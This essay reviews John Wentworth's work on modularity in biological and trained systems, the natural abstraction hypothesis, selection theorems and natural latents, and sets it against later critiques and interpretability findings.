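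Suppose one part makes a protein that switches on a second part. If an engineer adds a third part that responds to the same protein, its DNA will bind some of the protein molecules. That leaves fewer for the second part, so its output falls even though the part itself hasn't changed. Two parts can also affect each other without a direct connection. Both need the cell's limited supply of ribosomes, so when one makes more protein, the other makes less. Parts can slow the cell's growth, which changes how quickly their own proteins are diluted. The direction in which a neighbouring gene points can also affect how a part behaves.

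Such parts would have a high Q on a network map that showed only the intended connections, even though they affect one another. A modular map is therefore weaker evidence that people can understand the system piece by piece. However, engineers put these parts together recently, and natural selection has had much longer to deal with such problems in natural circuits. Engineers have also reduced several of these problems by adding feedback or placing a buffering device between two parts. Grunberg and Del Vecchio still describe chemotaxis as three modules that work largely independently, which agrees with Wentworth's account.

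### Do the modules match the environment?

The self-review's second premise also requires the modules to reflect the structure of the world. The strongest support for this is a mathematical model by Kashtan and colleagues, who prove that under modularly varying goals, the sizes and positions of the evolved modules match the groups of inputs and outputs that are correlated in the goals.

But this match is easier to get in the model than it would be in a cell. The same four numbers completely describe both the system's structure and its behaviour, so once the goals determine what the system must do, only one structure is possible. In real circuits, many different wirings can do the same job.

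*Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* studies a model in which two sets of connections evolve. When the goal was modular, the evolved structures were modular if mutations multiplied the strength of a connection by a random number, but not if they added a random number to it. Adding keeps creating new connections, which multiplying cannot do because an absent connection has a strength of zero.

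The retina experiment supports Wentworth in one respect, because more than half of the networks with connection costs separated left from right as the task did. If connection costs were the main cause of modularity, the second premise could still hold, although he would need a new explanation for the ribosome. But connection costs also increased modularity on a task that had no separate parts, though by less. And *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* shows that networks with low connection costs tend to be modular even when researchers generate them at random without a task. At least some modularity therefore comes from having few connections and doesn't reflect anything in the environment.

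*Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) evolved networks to forecast a chaotic system. The networks settled into a narrow, intermediate range of modularity, even though they weren't selected for it. This is more evidence that selection for performance can favour a particular degree of modularity even when the goal stays the same. But we still can't tell from a modularity score alone whether the networks' parts correspond to parts of the system they forecast.

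In the logic-circuit and retina experiments, the researchers also chose tasks with an obvious division and knew in advance which modules to look for. Researchers studying a natural environment don't start with a list of modules. Wentworth's list of what animals need to do (breathe, eat, move and reproduce) is already close to a list of organ systems, so it is not surprising that the two match. A fairer test would be to record how a habitat varies before looking at the organism, and then predict which of the organism's parts should be separate.

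## From the self-review to natural abstractions and selection theorems

The self-review's main addition to the 2019 posts was to join the two premises, which Wentworth had already done six months earlier in "Abstraction, Evolution and Gears" (June 2020), a post that links to *Evolution of Modularity*. He argued there that our universe abstracts well, but that it might not have. In a universe that worked like a cryptographic hash function, where every part of the output depends on every part of the input, nobody could predict anything without knowing nearly everything. He then repeated the modularity post's conclusion and added that a modular environment is essentially one that abstracts well.

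Three more of his posts, all from 2021, link to the modularity post: an April announcement of a research project, "What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?" in October, and "The Plan" in December. The October post reuses the modularity post's opening description of organisms almost word for word.

These links show that Wentworth kept using the 2019 material, but they don't establish where his ideas came from. He gave his own account in a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He had started with *E. coli* and financial markets in parallel. Biologists describe the bacterium as gathering information, modelling its surroundings and making decisions, but their equations describe only chemical levels rising and falling. Wentworth wanted a way to get from those equations to the bacterium's model of its surroundings. Markets puzzled him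 because a market can leave traders no free money to extract and still not behave like a single agent with consistent preferences.

By his own account, systems biology was one of Wentworth's two starting points. It is an inference that Alon's book in particular led to the mathematics Wentworth developed later, and his standard examples there are gases, dice and electronic circuits.

### What survives at a distance

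In his April 2021 announcement, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three claims. The first, which is also the self-review's first premise, is that short summaries of a system contain whatever matters far away from it. The second, which the self-review had only implied, is that these summaries are the concepts people use every day. The third, which is close to the corollary, is that many kinds of mind will learn approximately the same summaries.

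The mathematical version of the first premise is about independence. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two parts of the world that are far apart, and let Λ be a summary. The summary is good enough if:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by examining the details of the other. For example, an engineer can describe a resistor by the relation between its voltage and current, because the motion of its molecules gives no further information about a distant part of the circuit.

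Chaos is one reason to expect such summaries. When billiard balls collide, a small error in a ball's path can grow about thirtyfold each time, so seven collisions can multiply it by about 22 billion. Molecules in a box of gas collide constantly, and any uncertainty about their positions soon makes everything unpredictable except what the collisions conserve. An observer can still predict only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box.

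Wentworth generalised this in what he calls the telephone theorem. Suppose information about a system travels outward through a series of layers, each affecting only the next. A layer can lose information about the system but cannot recover what an earlier layer lost. If Iₙ is the amount left at layer n, then I₁ ≥ I₂ ≥ I₃ and so on. Because the amount cannot fall below zero, it must level off. Any information that reaches distant layers must therefore be almost perfectly conserved from one layer to the next.

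This does not prove the first premise, because the theorem would also hold in a universe that conserved every detail, where a summary would be as long as the system it summarised. Wentworth told Filan that most information is "presumably" not conserved so well, which is plausible for gases but has to be checked for everything else.

One reader of the self-review offered a reason to believe the premise without checking case by case. The reader started from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The rule is simple, yet people can build computers out of patterns in the grid. The reader guessed that a universe which allows computers made of smaller parts probably has many levels of analysis, and that we should expect to be in such a universe because we could not exist in any other kind. The argument is interesting, but it relies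 on a guess from one toy universe, and a universe could have many levels without having a short summary at each of them.

### Two conditions for a shared concept

A good summary is not yet a shared concept, because two minds could summarise the same system differently. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell spent much of 2023 and 2024 on this problem. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one mind's concept is guaranteed to be expressible in terms of another's. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations, such as the unknown bias of a coin. A latent Λ is natural over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

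- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, as in the equation above.
- **Redundancy.** Each part alone nearly determines Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε. Here H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits, and ε is a small number.

For example, a printer might pick red or blue at random, print two pages in that colour, and put an independent random digit on each. The colour is a natural latent because you can learn it from either page (redundancy), and once you know it, seeing one page doesn't help you predict the other's digit (mediation). The colour together with the first page's digit satisfies mediation but fails redundancy, since someone who sees only the second page is still missing log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. A constant latent satisfies redundancy but fails mediation, because it doesn't account for the pages' shared colour.

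Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. The exact case has a short proof. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and that X₁ alone determines Λ′, as does X₂ alone. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the values of Λ′ computed from each are also independent. But these values are always equal, which is possible for independent quantities only if neither varies, so Λ determines Λ′.

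The theorem holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The second batch nearly determines the majority in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most twice that uncertainty about the majority, or about 0.12 bits.

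The second theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and whose latents both satisfy mediation. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "only if" part holds because Bob could use all of X₁ as his latent, or all of X₂, so hers would have to be a function of each. In the printer example, if Alice thinks in terms of colour and Bob in terms of colour and the first digit, she can recover her concept from his.

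These results make the self-review's talk of shared structure much more exact. They also leave several gaps:

- Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only when the two parts are independent apart from something that both of them fix precisely.
- Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂ and on what to predict about them. Small errors in mediation and redundancy do little harm, but the theorem has no such tolerance for small disagreements about the predictions. A person and a neural network would usually have some.
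- Bob's latent might contain Alice's in a form that she would find very hard to extract. Wentworth himself pointed out to Filan that a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out, and still behave optimally.

The theorems also don't establish that minds will learn natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that many will, because a natural latent is the smallest sufficient summary, and a system with limited capacity should tend to use it. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives researchers a way to look for a natural latent without knowing it in advance, which is to redraw each part at random from the values that the other parts allow. In the printer example, the redrawn pages keep their colour and get new digits. If any approximate natural latent exists, the redrawn version is one too, with a somewhat larger but bounded error.

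### Selection theorems and the modularity project

The second premise, that selected systems come to reflect the structure of the world, needed different mathematics. Wentworth calls the results he wants selection theorems. Such a theorem has to specify the selection process, the range of environments, and the internal structure that a successful system will have. He distinguished abstraction, which concerns the structure of the world, from modularity, which concerns the structure inside the system, so that a theorem connecting them would be non-trivial.

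In October 2021 Wentworth named the evolution of modularity as a particularly promising case, because experimenters had simulation results but nobody had a general theorem. He thought theorists should look beyond the best possible designs, because evolution and training are more likely to find designs that are broad (small changes to their parameters do little harm) and robust (small changes to the environment do little harm). He expected both properties to favour modules.

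One of his arguments for this was flawed. He measured the breadth of a peak in performance by the determinant of a matrix of second derivatives, which for two parameters is f₁₁f₂₂ − f₁₂², where f₁₂ measures how strongly the parameters interact. Less interaction makes the determinant larger, and he took a large determinant to mean a broad peak. A reader correctly objected that large second derivatives make a peak narrow. Suppose, for example, that the loss in performance is ½(x² + y² + 2cxy), where c is the strength of the interaction. The area in which the loss stays below t is 2πt / √(1 − c²). Raising c from 0 to 0.8 makes this area two-thirds larger, so by this measure the design with more interaction has the broader peak. Wentworth conceded that he had plausibly made a sign error and that the whole argument might be backwards.

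A simpler argument of Wentworth's still holds. If a module has many internal parameters but affects the rest of the system in only a few ways, many internal changes should leave those effects unchanged.

The reader who found the error hoped to work on these questions at AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers. *Selection Theorems* is the series of posts from the modularity project that began there in 2022, with Wentworth as mentor, and later continued with outside funding. The project's members wanted to know what selects for modularity in any learned system, but they soon had trouble with definitions. They proposed that two goals differ modularly if there are two networks, one that does well on each goal, that are identical outside a single module. But a large network often needs only a tenth of its parameters for a task. A reader noticed that if you called that tenth a module, you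 could change all of it and leave the idle parameters alone, so almost any two goals would qualify. The group agreed that this was a serious problem.

They had no satisfactory measure of modularity in networks either. Counting connections is unreliable because two connections can cancel each other out. Measuring shared information is also unreliable, because two parts that never communicate will still share a lot of information if each contains enough to reconstruct the input. Wentworth made the same complaint to Filan about the usual modularity scores, and predicted that a theorem built on the wrong definition would need many assumptions to prove very little.

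After failing to reproduce the varying-goals effect in small neural networks, the project's members planned tests with a large set of random goals, all made of the same sub-tasks. No network would be given the same goal twice. In June 2022 they published a list of ten experiments in modularity and asked readers to run them. Wentworth still regarded the central question as wide open at the end of 2025. In *The Plan* (2025), the latest of his yearly updates, he writes that he and Lorell understand abstraction in physical systems much better than they understand how the structure of an environment gets into a trained network.

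A reader of that update suggested a reason for piecemeal structure that does not depend on the environment being modular. Training improves a network in small local steps. If a solution had 1,000 components and was useless until all of them were in place, the number of steps needed to find it would be exponential in 1,000. If the solution instead consisted of parts that each improved performance on their own, and the largest had 50 components, the number would be exponential in 50. Training should therefore find solutions that it can assemble in useful pieces. The reader had not worked this out properly or tested it, and pieces that a network learns one at a time could still end up tangled together. But if the argument is right, some of the structure inside networks comes from how they learn, which would weaken the inference from a network's parts to the structure of the world.

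### Evidence from trained networks

When Wentworth wrote the self-review, much of the evidence about the insides of neural networks came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Researchers had found many neurons in it that responded to recognisable things, and some that seemed to respond to unrelated things, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Filan and others had measured clusters in the wiring of trained networks.

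The usual explanation for the confusing neurons was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, now rejects this explanation for InceptionV1. He blames faults in the network's architecture and says weak tools made the problem look worse. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. He finds that 99 to 100% of them are when the network is given later improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data. He also reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

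This supports the claim that trained networks are human-understandable, though Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis in an informal essay, and "easily interpretable" is partly a matter of judgement. His comparison also complicates Wentworth's explanation. Under the corollary, a network's structure comes from its environment, but here the training data stayed the same and a change of architecture made the difference. Perhaps the better architecture only allows the network to reflect the structure of the data, but even then a suitable environment was evidently not enough by itself.

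Other researchers have become less ambitious. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report that their team at Google DeepMind moved during the preceding year from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working directly on practical safety problems. Teams can make such a move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that networks lack readable structure, but it does suggest that the structure was not easy to use.

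The self-review predicts modules, so individual neurons are also only part of the question. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, set out to treat the circuits inside a network as units that compete and survive during training, much as genes do in evolution, but came to think that the hard part was saying what counts as a circuit. The modularity project had run into much the same difficulty four years earlier.

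Wentworth and Lorell think that *different* networks largely learn the same things. They cite 2024 work by Minyoung Huh and colleagues on similarities between the internal representations of different models, and engineers' success in merging several models into one. The merging is the weaker evidence, because engineers usually merge models adapted from the same original, which would share features anyway.

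All such comparisons are hard to interpret because most large networks learn from text and pictures that people made. Training a network to predict English captions strongly pushes it toward the concepts of English speakers, whatever the physical world is like. Two networks could therefore resemble each other, and us, because they learned from us. Wentworth's 2021 project included an experiment that would avoid this problem by training a network in a simulated world whose abstractions the experimenter already knows, then looking for those abstractions inside the network. He hoped eventually to build an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that could find the natural abstractions in any environment.

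### Objections and later plans

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published the most detailed critique of this work, *Natural Abstractions*, in 2023. They separate the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from the hypothesis that Wentworth's mathematics of redundant information describes those abstractions. The distinction matters for the evidence about networks because two models could share features that don't meet the conditions on a natural latent. They also formally prove several of his results, including the telephone theorem, and criticise the research's progress, relevance to alignment and methods. Another researcher, who had studied Wentworth's work for some time, wrote around then that Wentworth's intuitions were good but his technical ideas were oversold.

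Wentworth and Lorell developed natural latents toward the end of that year. Wentworth says the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics was that it handled approximation poorly, and that natural latents basically solved this. That is a substantial improvement, because hardly anything in the real world meets the conditions exactly.

Readers of the 2021 announcement had a different worry, which better theorems would not remove. People with nearly identical brains use different concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators, for example, imagine a third island during a voyage and track its position against the stars. The island may not exist, but some Western anthropologists took it to be an emergency refuge. The navigators had great difficulty with Western charts. Both groups crossed the same kind of sea, so the sea alone did not determine their concepts.

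Wentworth accepts that minds differ in which abstractions they use; people who live near the equator, for example, may never need a concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are discrete, so two people who both have a concept of snow will not have slightly different versions of it. This would explain how a child can learn a word from one or two examples. But the claim describes a weaker form of convergence than the self-review suggests, and it does not guarantee that an AI system will have the concepts its developers are looking for.

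That guarantee is important to his plans. Wentworth hopes to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI system's internal concepts, find one that would make a good goal, and redirect the system toward it. He has become more confident that this is possible in principle. He once put about 70% on both the natural abstraction hypothesis being true and the things people value being natural abstractions, and later raised this to at least 85%. He was less sure whether "human values" is itself a natural abstraction. One reader of the 2025 update doubted even the first part, because concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a human-like mind.

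In *The Plan*, Wentworth calls natural latents a foothold and says he now works mainly on finding the next one. Natural latents specify which information has to travel between parts of a system, but much less about how a mind should represent it or what laws relate one summary to another. He also asks why technical diagrams almost always consist of boxes joined by lines, and whether all natural abstractions have that form. A reader replied that people draw only the diagrams they can follow, and that nobody draws one to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not at −96°C because it would need a vast number of arrows. Readers had noticed the same selection effect in Alon's textbook six years earlier.
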